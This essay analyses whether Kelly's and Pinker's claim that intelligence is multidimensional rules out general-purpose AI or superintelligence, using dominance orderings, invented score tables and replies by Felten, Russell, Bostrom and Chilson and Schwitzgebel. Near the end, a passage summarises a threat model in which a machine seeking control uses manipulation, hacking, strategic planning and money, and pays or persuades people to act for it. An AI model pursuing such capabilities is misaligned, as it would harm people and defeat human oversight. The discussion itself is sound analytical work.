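# Does "Intelligence Is Multidimensional" Rule Out General-Purpose AI?

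## What Kelly and Pinker claimed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people need their minds for, such as playing chess, recognising a face or translating a letter. For most of its history the field produced specialised systems, each good for one task or a narrow family of tasks. A chess engine, for example, cannot translate a letter. From the start, some researchers wanted a single system that could handle many kinds of problem, as a person can. Some of them also expect such a system to keep improving until it far exceeds human ability.

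In 2017 and 2018, Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker argued that this expectation rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. Kelly writes about technology and was the founding executive editor of *Wired*. Pinker is a psychologist at Harvard University who writes on language, the mind and human progress. They claimed that no single scale can rank all minds, that no mind is a universal learner (one that would succeed at every possible task), and that intelligence cannot grow without bound. Both men and their critics move quickly from one claim to the next, but a person can hold any one of them and reject the other two. Each claim also has stronger and weaker versions. Hardly anyone would deny the weakest, but the strongest, if true, would rule out machines that people now use every day.

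General-purpose AI means one system that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. It need not do every task, or be the best at any of them, just as a family doctor deals with most complaints without being the best in town at any. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same definition. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its maker sells it, and can be built into a variety of other firms' products. Neither definition requires human-level ability or mastery of everything. The older term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is looser. Some people use it for a system that matches a person at most mental work, others for something close to omniscience, and much of the disagreement comes from that ambiguity.

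The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularize the term, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition allows for a few domains in which people remain better.

Kelly and Pinker made their case several years before today's general-purpose AI systems were on sale. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. Engineers have the model guess the next word or word fragment throughout an enormous quantity of writing, and adjust the numbers inside it slightly whenever a guess is poor. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the first such chatbot that the general public could easily use, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in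 The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. It wrote essays, poems and rap lyrics, did students' homework and produced convincing peer reviews of scientific papers. Rivals such as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude soon followed.

### Kelly's essay

Kelly published his essay on Backchannel, an online magazine about technology, on 25 April 2017. He also keeps it on his website, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He began with a question that audiences asked after his talks, whether computers will become so much smarter than people that they take all the jobs and resources and humanity dies out. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, among others, took the possibility seriously, and nine experts on a conference panel had recently agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and close. Kelly identified five assumptions behind this view. He thought none of them had any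 evidence, and he answered each with a counter-claim that he called a heresy.

| | Assumption that Kelly attacks | His counter-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| 2 | We will make AIs into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans lack general-purpose minds, and AIs will lack them too |
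| 3 | We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will constrain the copying of human thought in other media |
| 4 | Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| 5 | An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The assumptions and Kelly's counter-claims don't match exactly. The first assumption is about speed, but the first counter-claim is about measurement, and Kelly doesn't discuss speed until his fourth heading.

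Kelly's main target is the graph on which Bostrom and others draw intelligence as one rising line, with a small animal at the low end and a genius further up. He compares this line to the decibel scale for loudness, and then to a ladder. People used to arrange living things on a ladder too, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and humans at the top, but biologists have abandoned it. Every species alive today descends from an unbroken chain of some three billion years of successful reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. A better diagram is a disc that branches outward, with all living species on the rim. Kelly thinks we should abandon the ladder of intelligence as well. If it existed, he says, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale from least to most intelligent, and nobody has evidence for any such ranking. He allows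 that animals might share some general intelligence, but says no one has a single measure for it, only many measures for many types of cognition.

Kelly then returns to the squirrel, which can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. No human can do this, but the squirrel's other abilities are weaker than ours. Kelly thinks machines already fit the same pattern, since a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic and a search engine stores more pages than any scholar could remember. He expects engineers to keep inventing ways of thinking that don't exist in nature, as they invented the propeller and the fixed wing instead of copying the flapping of birds. He argues that each such mind will exceed us in some dimensions, and that people will be tempted to call it smarter when "different" is the better word. He also considers the objection that one machine might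 someday combine enough of these abilities. He replies that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Kelly's second counter-claim is about generality. He argues that if minds occupy a vast space of possibilities, the human mind is one very particular kind, with no central place in that space, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He grants that engineers could build a mind like a Swiss-army knife, which does many things passably and none of them very well. But he says that all things "made or born" obey a rule of trade-offs, under which nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything must do each thing less well than a specialist. He offers this rule as an engineering maxim and does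 not test it on data about minds, saying only that he sees no evidence of an intelligence that could escape it.

Kelly's concession about the knife matters more than he acknowledges. A mind that does many things passably is, or nearly is, a general-purpose system in the modest sense that EU lawmakers gave the phrase. Kelly denies the existence of a different kind of mind, one at the peak of every dimension at once.

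The third counter-claim is about universal computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, roughly, any computer can carry out any computation that another can, given unlimited memory and time. Believers in machine minds infer that silicon could run a human mind. Kelly replies that no real computer has unlimited memory or time, and that when time matters, the material a computation runs on affects which kinds of thinking it can do well. He argues that a very human-like mind would need something very like human tissue, and that at that point having a child would cost less. This may be true, but it concerns whether a machine could think like a person. A machine could be good at many things while thinking in an entirely foreign way, as Kelly himself predicts.

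Under his fourth heading, Kelly argues that the idea of an intelligence that keeps improving itself depends on a scale with no end. No other known physical quantity has one, he says, since temperature, speed, space and time are all finite. He asks why the limit should be far above us but doesn't answer either way. He could find no evidence that the output of AI was doubling at any regular interval, though the resources going into it plainly were. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels. Each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity, Kurzweil explained, and since those inputs do grow exponentially, the levels arrive at a steady pace. He was still comfortable with his forecast for 2029. Kelly took this steady pace to be almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

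Under the same heading he lists minds that he thinks possible, and some are hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. One is "a general problem-solving mind, but without any self-awareness". Another is a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one still. The first would have the generality that Kelly denies in his second counter-claim. The second relies on calling one mind "greater" than another, a kind of comparison he has told his readers is meaningless.

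In the last counter-claim, Kelly rejects what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of brainpower holds progress back. Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics. Nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything written on the subject and thinking about it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because metabolism can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers pick promising paths, but they run faster than reality only because they leave things out, and someone must still check them against reality.

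Kelly ends with more doubt than his title suggests. In the text on The Technium, he admits that he could be wrong, that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that there is a remote chance of a runaway superhuman AI. He compares that risk to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern everything else.

### Pinker's version

Pinker set out his doubts in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a defence of reason, science and the record of human progress, and then in "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", an essay for *Possible Minds*, a collection of responses to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In the essay he fully accepts the founding idea of AI, that thinking is information processing. He holds that a machine that thinks is proof that thought needs no soul and no miraculous property of nerve tissue. He also argues that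 intelligence does not imply a wish to dominate, and that the two occur together in humans only because natural selection combined them.

Pinker rejects the idea that intelligence is an elixir, a substance that animals have a little of, humans have more of, and a future machine could have so much of that it could solve any problem. He describes intelligence instead as a "contraption of gadgets", software modules that each acquire, or are programmed with, the knowledge needed to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. People have gadgets for finding food, winning friends, charming mates and bringing up children. Computers may share some of these, such as one for recognising faces, lack others, and have some that people don't, such as those for simulating the climate or sorting millions of accounting records. In his view, different problems require different knowledge, so nothing corresponds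 to the general problem-solving power that an elixir would provide.

Pinker reaches a conclusion close to Kelly's by a different argument. Kelly argues from geometry and trade-offs, holding that gaining strength in one direction means losing it in another, while Pinker argues from how knowledge is acquired. He compares the AGI of the doomsday stories to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and momentum of every particle in the universe and uses the laws of physics to work out the whole future. He says no machine will be such a demon, because a real system has to learn about the messy world by interacting with it, one domain at a time, at the speed at which events happen. He adds that faster chips don't change this, and neither does reading the whole internet, which is still a finite body of data.

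Pinker's account of intelligence as a collection of gadgets leaves open whether one machine could hold a great many of them. By his own description people do, and they handle an enormous range of tasks. His account rules out an elixir that could solve any problem, but whether it rules out general-purpose AI depends on how many gadgets one system can hold and whether each has to be built separately.

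In the same essay, Pinker also argued from the limits of existing AI systems. He wrote that they were nowhere near general intelligence, "if that concept is even coherent". They succeeded only where the inputs and outputs were well defined, the training data gigantic, the measure of success immediate, the environment unchanging, and no stepwise or abstract reasoning was needed. He described each as an "idiot savant", with a brittle command of what its makers had set it up to do and little ability to do anything else. This was a reasonable description of the chess engines and image classifiers of 2018. It is also the part of his argument most vulnerable to later developments, because it describes particular systems and others have been built since.

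### The restatements, 2018 to 2026

Pinker has returned to the subject many times, and his wording has shifted. In April 2018, in an email interview published as *Steven Pinker*, the magazine Quillette asked him about Elon Musk's distinction between narrow AI, such as the kind that steers a car, and general AI, which might be millions of times more powerful. Pinker answered that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept". He called it a sloppy extrapolation from the differences among human beings. He added that intelligence must be defined relative to goals and the knowledge needed to reach them.

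In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (February 2023), Pinker was impressed by ChatGPT. He said he would not have guessed that statistical patterns in half a trillion words, stored in 100 billion adjustable numbers, could yield the Gettysburg Address in the style of Donald Trump. He had feared that ChatGPT would spoil the lecture in which, for 25 years, he had shown students that AI lacks common sense. It didn't, because when told that Mabel was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., ChatGPT could not tell him whether she was alive at noon.

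The example was now a single program that wrote plausible prose on almost any subject and made silly mistakes on almost any subject, rather than a savant who could do one thing. Pinker nevertheless rejected the concept of AGI more firmly. Asked whether AGI was possible, he left out his earlier "probably" and called it "incoherent, like a 'general machine' is incoherent". He said real intelligence consists of algorithms for particular kinds of problems in particular kinds of worlds. He predicted that we would probably always have devices that exceed humans at some challenges and fall short at others, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially.

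In May 2025 Pinker spoke to the *New York Times* for an article discussed on Slashdot under the title *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*. He called current systems "very impressive gadgets". He said that a system better than humans in one way "will not necessarily be better in other ways", and that nothing could automatically solve every problem, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is milder than his position in 2023, and few people who expect general-purpose AI would dispute either claim.

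The latest round began in September 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in five or more, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined and defended his position in writing in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. Alexander (2026) reproduces the passage on intelligence word for word in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In it, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient machine. He describes any intelligent system as "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but not others" and says it can know about the world only what observation and experiment supply. The word "incoherent" does not appear in that passage. His description fits a thermostat, a chess engine, a human being and the most capable language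 model equally well, so it is hard to refute but also hard to use against anyone's forecast.

Alexander argues that at each stage since 2019, Pinker has doubted that language models would get much more intelligent, and that each time they have. Pinker grants at least part of this. In *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relays a report by the news site The Decoder that he admits underestimating how capable the models would become. This forecasting error doesn't by itself show that Pinker is wrong about what intelligence is, but it is a reason to re-examine the theory that led him to expect too little.

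Pinker has not abandoned the theory. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) returns to the scepticism of his 2018 book at much greater length, this time arguing against a scenario in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir. A satire is weak evidence of anyone's views, but Pinker drew the same contrast in *Possible Minds*.

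### Eight readings

The two men's sentences sort into eight distinct claims. They differ a great deal in how much they assert, and the wording shows it.

On the scale:

1. No single order takes in all minds. "There isn't a one-dimensional scale of intelligence that embraces all conceivable minds," Pinker told the Harvard Gazette. Kelly's version is that "there is no ladder of intelligence".
2. The phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kelly: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

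Kelly moves from the first claim to the second with the word "so" and never defends the step. Reading 1 requires only that some pairs of minds can't be compared, as is arguably true of the squirrel and the human. Reading 2 requires that no mind could count as smarter than a human one, whatever it could do. Pinker comes close to the same position in *Possible Minds*, where he calls it "nonsensical" to ask when an AI will exceed human-level intelligence.

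On the learner:

3. No system can master every possible task. Pinker, again to the Harvard Gazette: "There is no omniscient and omnipotent wonder algorithm."
4. No system is competent across the range of things people do. Kelly: "Humans do not have general purpose minds, and neither will AIs."
5. A general system cannot outperform specialised ones. Kelly: "You can't have a general multi-purpose unit outperform specialized functions."

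Of the eight readings, reading 4 is the one that would rule out general-purpose AI in the ordinary sense, but it is also the one Kelly and Pinker least clearly held. Kelly's sentence supports it only if "general purpose" means broadly competent. If he meant a mind that excels at everything, as his remarks on trade-offs suggest, the sentence amounts to reading 3, a modest claim, and the no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory supports a version of it. Pinker's support for reading 4 lies mainly in the "idiot savant" passage, which describes the machines of the time. Reading 5 is bolder and more useful, since anyone can test a general system against a specialised one. Kelly doesn't specify how much computing power each system gets, or whether the specialised system is from this year or last year.

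Both men also predict that no single machine will beat people at everything, a forecast that none of the three quite captures. A machine that handled the whole range of human tasks competently would refute reading 4, but the forecast would still hold if the machine were worse than a good nurse at nursing or a good plumber at plumbing.

On growth:

6. Intelligence has no infinite scale. Kelly: "Dimensions of intelligence are not infinite."
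7. Humans may already be near the maximum. Kelly: "Why can't we be at the maximum?"
8. Thinking alone cannot solve problems that need experiments. Kelly, on cancer and longevity: "These are problems that thinking alone cannot solve."

Reading 6 is compatible with a ceiling just above Einstein or one a million times higher, so it does little to rule out superintelligence unless it is combined with reading 7. Kelly poses reading 7 as a question and offers no evidence for it. Pinker criticizes the picture of intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency" but does not suggest that humans are near any upper limit.

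Kelly and Pinker agree more fully on Reading 8 than on any other growth claim. Kelly points to the slowness of cells and the need for colliders, and Pinker to the fact that knowledge comes from testing explanations against reality. The claim implies a limit on how quickly any mind, however good, could turn thought into cures or machines. Kelly still expects AI to speed up scientific discovery significantly.

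## Evidence from logic: what having many dimensions rules out

Kelly moves from reading 1, that no single order ranks all minds, to reading 2, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Checking this step requires no data about brains or computers, only a distinction between two kinds of order and a few made-up scores.

### Full orders, partial orders and dominance

A full order ranks every pair of things in a set. For example, given any two people, either one is taller or they are the same height. The ladder of intelligence that Kelly attacks is a full order, as is the decibel scale he compares it to.

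A partial order, such as descent within a family, ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. A grandmother comes before her daughter and the daughter before the granddaughter, so the grandmother also comes before the granddaughter. Two sisters are unranked because neither descends from the other. Being unranked differs from being tied. If two people tie in height, anyone shorter than one is also shorter than the other, but a woman's daughter doesn't descend from the woman's sister.

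Dominance gives a partial order on minds with several abilities. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability considered and better on at least one. Suppose we score a person and two AI models from 0 to 100 on four abilities, using invented numbers.

| | Language | Maths | Memory | Manual skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 70 | 40 | 30 | 90 |
| Old model | 40 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
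| New model | 85 | 95 | 95 | 10 |

The new model dominates the old one because it scores higher in every column. "More capable" has an exact meaning here. Because each comparison stays within one column, we don't have to decide how to weight memory against maths, or assume that ten points of memory and ten points of maths are similar amounts.

Neither the new model nor the person dominates the other, because the model leads on language, maths and memory while the person leads by a long way on manual skill. Ranking them means combining each one's scores into a single number, which requires choosing weights. With equal weights, the model averages 71.25 and the person 57.5. The owner of a joinery workshop might instead give manual skill a weight of 0.7 and the other abilities 0.1 each, and then the person scores 77 and the model 34.5. If the other three abilities share the remaining weight equally,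 the two tie when manual skill has a weight of 0.36, and the person leads above that. The scores don't determine whether the weight should be above or below 0.36.

The old model scores lower than the new one under both sets of weights, 32.5 to 71.25 and 13 to 34.5, and it would score lower under any other set that gives every ability some weight. The difference between two weighted averages is the sum of the differences on each ability, each multiplied by its weight, and when one system dominates, none of those differences favours the other. Every choice of weights agrees on the winner only when one system dominates, because otherwise a judge can make either system win by putting enough weight on an ability where it leads.

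Having many dimensions isn't enough to rule out a single ladder of intelligence. If every mind that was better at one thing were better at everything else too, all minds could still be ranked in one order, even if intelligence had a hundred dimensions. Kelly needs minds that are each better than the other at something, and his example is the squirrel that remembers its acorns. A post in The New Atlantis supporting him says that dogs follow human tone of voice, gesture and posture in ways that chimpanzees can't, but can't use tools as crows do, so asking which of the three is the most intelligent isn't really meaningful. One such pair is enough to establish reading 1. People can still rank all minds by giving each dimension a fixed weight, but the ranking then depends on the weights they chose.

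Reading 2 doesn't follow. If the new model scored 90 for manual skill and its other scores stayed the same, it would dominate the person. "Smarter than this person" would then accurately describe the model on these four abilities. The phrase has a meaning because it could be true or false of a machine, whether or not anyone can build one that it describes.

Kelly had a better defence available than the one he gave, because dominance gets harder to achieve as the list of abilities grows. If a separate coin toss decided which of two minds scored higher on each ability, the chance that one would dominate the other would be 1 in 8 with four abilities, 1 in 512 with ten, and about 1 in 524,000 with twenty. Kelly imagines hundreds of dimensions. With that many independent dimensions, "smarter than humans" would mean something but would almost never apply. This defence is weak because it assumes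 that abilities are independent. The New Atlantis post grants that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, though its writer doesn't think this damages the argument. It does, because dominance is no longer so unlikely when abilities rise together. How strongly they rise together, in people and in machines, has to be measured.

### Two replies to Kelly

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly in 2017 in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that all five of Kelly's heresies could be true and superintelligence could still exist. A superintelligence only has to outperform us, so it need not resemble human thought or grow without limit.

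Felten split Kelly's first heresy into two claims. The first was that intelligence has several dimensions rather than one. Felten took no position on this for humans and thought the question open for machines. He noted that AI engineers had so far built separate solutions to separate problems, which might prove permanent or might give way to some unified capability. The second claim was that if intelligence does have several dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Felten said bluntly that this was wrong. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging which pitches to swing at, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is still vastly better at the position than Felten, because each is far better than he is at every one of those skills.

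The example also shows a limit of comparison, though Felten doesn't use it that way. If one major-league centre fielder is faster and another is a stronger hitter, there may well be no way to rank them against each other, but nobody concludes from this that professionals are no better than professors.

A reader objected in the comments that everyone knows the component skills of a centre fielder, but nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. This is a fair criticism of Felten's analogy, because dominance always depends on which dimensions are listed, and a critic can usually break it by adding one more. The problem is smaller when the list consists of tasks rather than hidden faculties. People may never agree on how many kinds of intelligence there are, but they can agree that they want contracts translated, bugs found and X-rays read, and they can score a machine on each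 task.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied to Kelly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). That October, *IEEE Spectrum* published an adapted chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, in which Russell concedes more than Felten does. He accepts that humans can't be ranked in strict order of intelligence, because one person may have more spatial ability than another but less social ability. He also calls it quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. He then gives the dominance reply, that a machine could exceed people on every relevant dimension and would be smarter "even by Kelly's strict standards". He considers this a rather strong assumption and doesn't rely on it. His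 other reply, about chimpanzees, works even when neither side dominates.

### Superintelligence without a scale

Kelly criticized Bostrom for placing intelligence on a line. In the talk excerpted in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Nick Bostrom TED Talk*, AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot", and moments later passes the physicist Ed Witten. This story requires a full or nearly full ordering of intelligence because it is about the distances between points on a line.

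Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, because we can compare a machine with humans in each domain without combining the results into one score. The definition differs from strict dominance, which would mean winning in every domain, because it requires more than a narrow lead but allows a few losses. Because it allows losses, it doesn't produce a scale for ranking systems. With ten systems and ten abilities, each system could beat the next on nine of the abilities, and the tenth could beat the first in the same way, so there would be no way to order them from best to worst. This isn't a problem for Bostrom's definition, because he only compares machines with humanity.

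The philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good's machine has to beat the best human at each activity, which is much stricter than beating any given person at all of them. The requirement is still definite, and it doesn't involve a single scale of intelligence.

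Bostrom himself doesn't insist on the line. Asked in AI Podcast's *Nick Bostrom* whether Google or Twitter might already be a superintelligence, he said the answer depends mostly on how one resolves the vagueness of "intelligence" and "human level". A search engine is superhuman at retrieving text but can't do a vast number of other things, and he pictured it as one spike of superintelligence with roughly zero everywhere else. He also said that the idea of a human equivalent starts to break down under close inspection. So Kelly's criticism undermines the diagram and any forecast that depends on the distances between the mouse, the chimpanzee and the physicist on it, but it doesn't affect the definition of superintelligence.

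The lack of a single scale also doesn't rule out general-purpose AI. A system's breadth depends on how many tasks it does competently, and we can count those without ranking minds. Suppose a score of 60 counts as competent. The person in the table is then competent at two of the four abilities, the old model at one and the new model at three. Suppose we add a machine that scores 60 on everything, which is more or less the Swiss-army knife that Kelly grants engineers could build. It neither dominates nor is dominated by any of the other three, so it can't be ranked above or below them, but it is the only one competent at all four abilities. The lack of a scale therefore doesn't support Reading 4, that no system can be competent across the range of things people do. Reading 4 would need a reason why a high score in one column forces a low score in another, such as Kelly's rule of trade-offs,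 which is a claim about engineering that logic can't establish.

### The best recent case against the line

The most careful defence of the multidimensional view is *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026). It builds on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, and argues against the "linear model" of intelligence. In the summary on Schwitzgebel's blog, this model ranks frogs above nematode worms, cats above frogs, apes above cats and humans above apes. People then place machines on the same line, with "narrow" AI below us, artificial general intelligence level with us and superintelligence above. The objection is to the ranking, not to any claim about speed, so it also applies to graphs of intelligence rising exponentially over time, which put a single quantity on the vertical axis.

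They object that the point marked "human level" on this line is both shifting and parochial. Chess counted as a summit of human intellect until machines mastered it. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, so why aren't they the standard? People learn languages easily, but they reason badly about abstract propositions, hold very little in working memory and forget what they have learned. A standard based on human abilities favors whatever our species happens to be good at.

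The philosophers' third complaint is about weights. Suppose someone lists every type of task, weights each by importance, scores a system on all of them and combines the results. The formula could be sophisticated, so that hopeless failure at something important lowers the total however well the system does elsewhere. This formula, "Model X", might give the system an intelligence of 3.56. The philosophers argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

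This is right about the person and the new model but wrong about the new model and the old one, which every Model Y ranks in the same order as Model X, however much the size of the gap differs. That holds for their more sophisticated formula as well as for weighted averages, as long as doing better at a task never lowers the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't discuss dominance, but they rely on something like it when they concede that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A comparison on which nearly all plausible measures agree doesn't need a single scale. They also quote a passage from Bostrom's book to show that he thinks of intelligence as a line. There he puts the AI of 2014 far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", a claim that doesn't require a line. But he does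 need one a few sentences later, when he has the machine reach parity with humans at a particular point in time, because the reasonable metrics will stop agreeing long before then and will each give a different date.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel see a deeper problem behind the trouble with weights, which is that "general intelligence" may not refer to any single thing. Picking out the shapes of objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle both take a great deal of computation, but it isn't clear why they should count as parts of one faculty. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they have human-level general intelligence, because IQ scores need not correlate with the same things in machines as they do in people.

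They disagree with Kelly that general intelligence is a myth and with Pinker that it is "incoherent". By general intelligence they mean a capacity to use information to pursue many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting. It comes in degrees, along a huge number of dimensions at once, because even the simplest system that uses information can succeed somewhere and no finite system could succeed everywhere. Humans are narrow too. Almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or the middle of the sky, and none of us can sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, and they would scrap the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

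A reader who accepts all this can still call a system general-purpose, meaning that it achieves many goals in many settings that people care about. The philosophers object that human concerns are a tiny and self-centred sample of all possible tasks. That objection matters for ranking minds independently of human purposes, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a system, or a government deciding whether to regulate one, can reasonably judge it by human concerns. The philosophers' own conclusion allows for this, since they describe general intelligence as "always relative to the range of goals and environments of interest". Bostrom's definition also refers to "domains of interest", so the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests.

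They ask how familiar AI is instead of placing it on a line. An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it works or behaves like ours. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate. AI has never had to do either, and they call it the strangest intelligence we have yet met. It will combine superhuman ability with failure, sometimes within a single subject. Strange systems can still be compared with people. *Superhuman* and *subhuman* are comparisons, made one ability at a time, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the alien character of language models, notes that researchers can compare a radically non-human system with people on planning, learning or scientific ability.

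If intelligence has many dimensions, a mistake that no human would make shows a blind spot, whereas on a single scale it might show that a system is nowhere near our level. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, and an image-recognition program will give it a wildly wrong label. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People have blind spots too, since optical illusions fool us all, and nobody takes that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

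This weakens Pinker's argument from ChatGPT's slip about Mabel. The slip was real, but it alone is little evidence of what else the program could do. The same objection applies equally to treating one spectacular success, such as a high IQ score, as evidence of broad ability. Either conclusion requires testing many different things.

The least secure part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper is their forecast that an AI system is much more likely to have a mixture of superhuman strengths and subhuman gaps than to outperform people at virtually every intellectual task. They argue that as long as machines are built differently from us, we will probably keep some areas of strength. Different construction does make different profiles of ability likely, but it doesn't guarantee that each profile is better at something. A pocket calculator and a clerk with a pencil work by entirely different methods,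 yet there is no kind of arithmetic at which the clerk is faster. Multidimensionality is compatible with both their forecast and its opposite, so the forecast needs support from evidence about what machines can learn to do.

### Being ahead on the abilities that matter

Schneider warns that people who wait for a human-like machine as the sign that superintelligence is coming may miss it, so being unable to rank machines against us overall is little reason to relax. Chatbots already surpass people in some respects, and a developer would have to "dumb down" those skills to match an ordinary human across the board. In the table, the new model can raise its manual skill from 10 to 89 and still be impossible to rank against the person, but at 90 it dominates. At no point on the way is it the person's equal in any ordinary sense, or even much like the person.

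Russell uses chimpanzees to make a different point, which doesn't depend on dominance at any stage. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits, which are a human invention. Russell says that, by Kelly's argument, humans would therefore not be smarter than chimpanzees, and the phrase "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless. He calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow them to, and to the species that people have already wiped out.

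Russell's argument is good, but it doesn't prove that humans are smarter than chimpanzees. A defender of reading 2 could still refuse to call humans smarter. Russell shows that this refusal would make no difference to the chimpanzees, because their situation depends on particular human abilities, whatever anyone calls them. Bostrom (2009) had made a similar observation years earlier in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He wrote that humanity dominates the Earth because of the ingenuity of its brains, not because of any special strength of muscle or sharpness of teeth. Other animals were stronger or had sharper teeth, but that did not make them dominant.

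A person worried about control has reason to ask about a few abilities and ignore most of the rest. Bostrom lists them in his 2014 book, as summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter. A machine that wanted to take control of the world would benefit most from being good at improving its own intelligence, planning towards distant goals against opposition, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom measures each ability relative to other agents, so a lead over rivals matters more than an absolute score. A machine could be bad at poetry, nursing and football and still be ahead on all six. According to the notes, he also suggests that some narrow skills can produce others. For example, a machine that is very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked.

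Chalmers applies similar reasoning to runaway improvement, which seems to depend on a single growing quantity. According to *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a blog post that lays out the debate, he holds that the argument needs only some capacity that can amplify itself and that goes along with others of practical importance, such as the ability to do science. This capacity need not be a truly general one called intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are correct that a literal "intelligence explosion" presupposes a scale of intelligence, but a believer can restate the idea as an explosion in the ability to design machines and lose very little. The restatement doesn't settle whether design ability would in fact amplify itself, or whether other abilities would follow.

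Reassuringly, the same blog post points out that ability is different from power, so a brilliant mind might have no means of acting on the world. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a language model on a server in a desert with no electricity, which would achieve nothing. In the invented table, the person's 90 for manual skill is an advantage as long as the machine needs somebody to lay its cables and repair its cooling. Bostrom thinks this offers little protection. He told his podcast interviewer that being able to type text on a screen would be ample for a superintelligence to affect the world. Presumably he thinks a machine could pay or persuade people to do manual work for it, as many humans who can't lay cables already do. If so, the person's lead in manual skill protects him only as long as the model, which scores 85 for language, can't persuade him to work for it.

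## Evidence from correlations between test scores

The coin-toss calculation gave Kelly his best defence, because a mind that has to win twenty independent tosses will almost never win them all. But abilities aren't independent if minds that are good at one are usually good at the others. Psychologists have measured this tendency in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models. The results bear on reading 1, that minds can't all be ranked in a single order. If abilities rise together across a group of minds, its members can almost be ranked in a single order, even though the abilities remain distinct.

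### What Spearman found in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who scored well on one kind of mental test tended to score well on other kinds. Researchers measure this relationship with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 means that neither helps predict the other, and a negative value means that high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other. Psychologists call Spearman's pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than most people to be good at mentally rotating shapes, although there are many exceptions.

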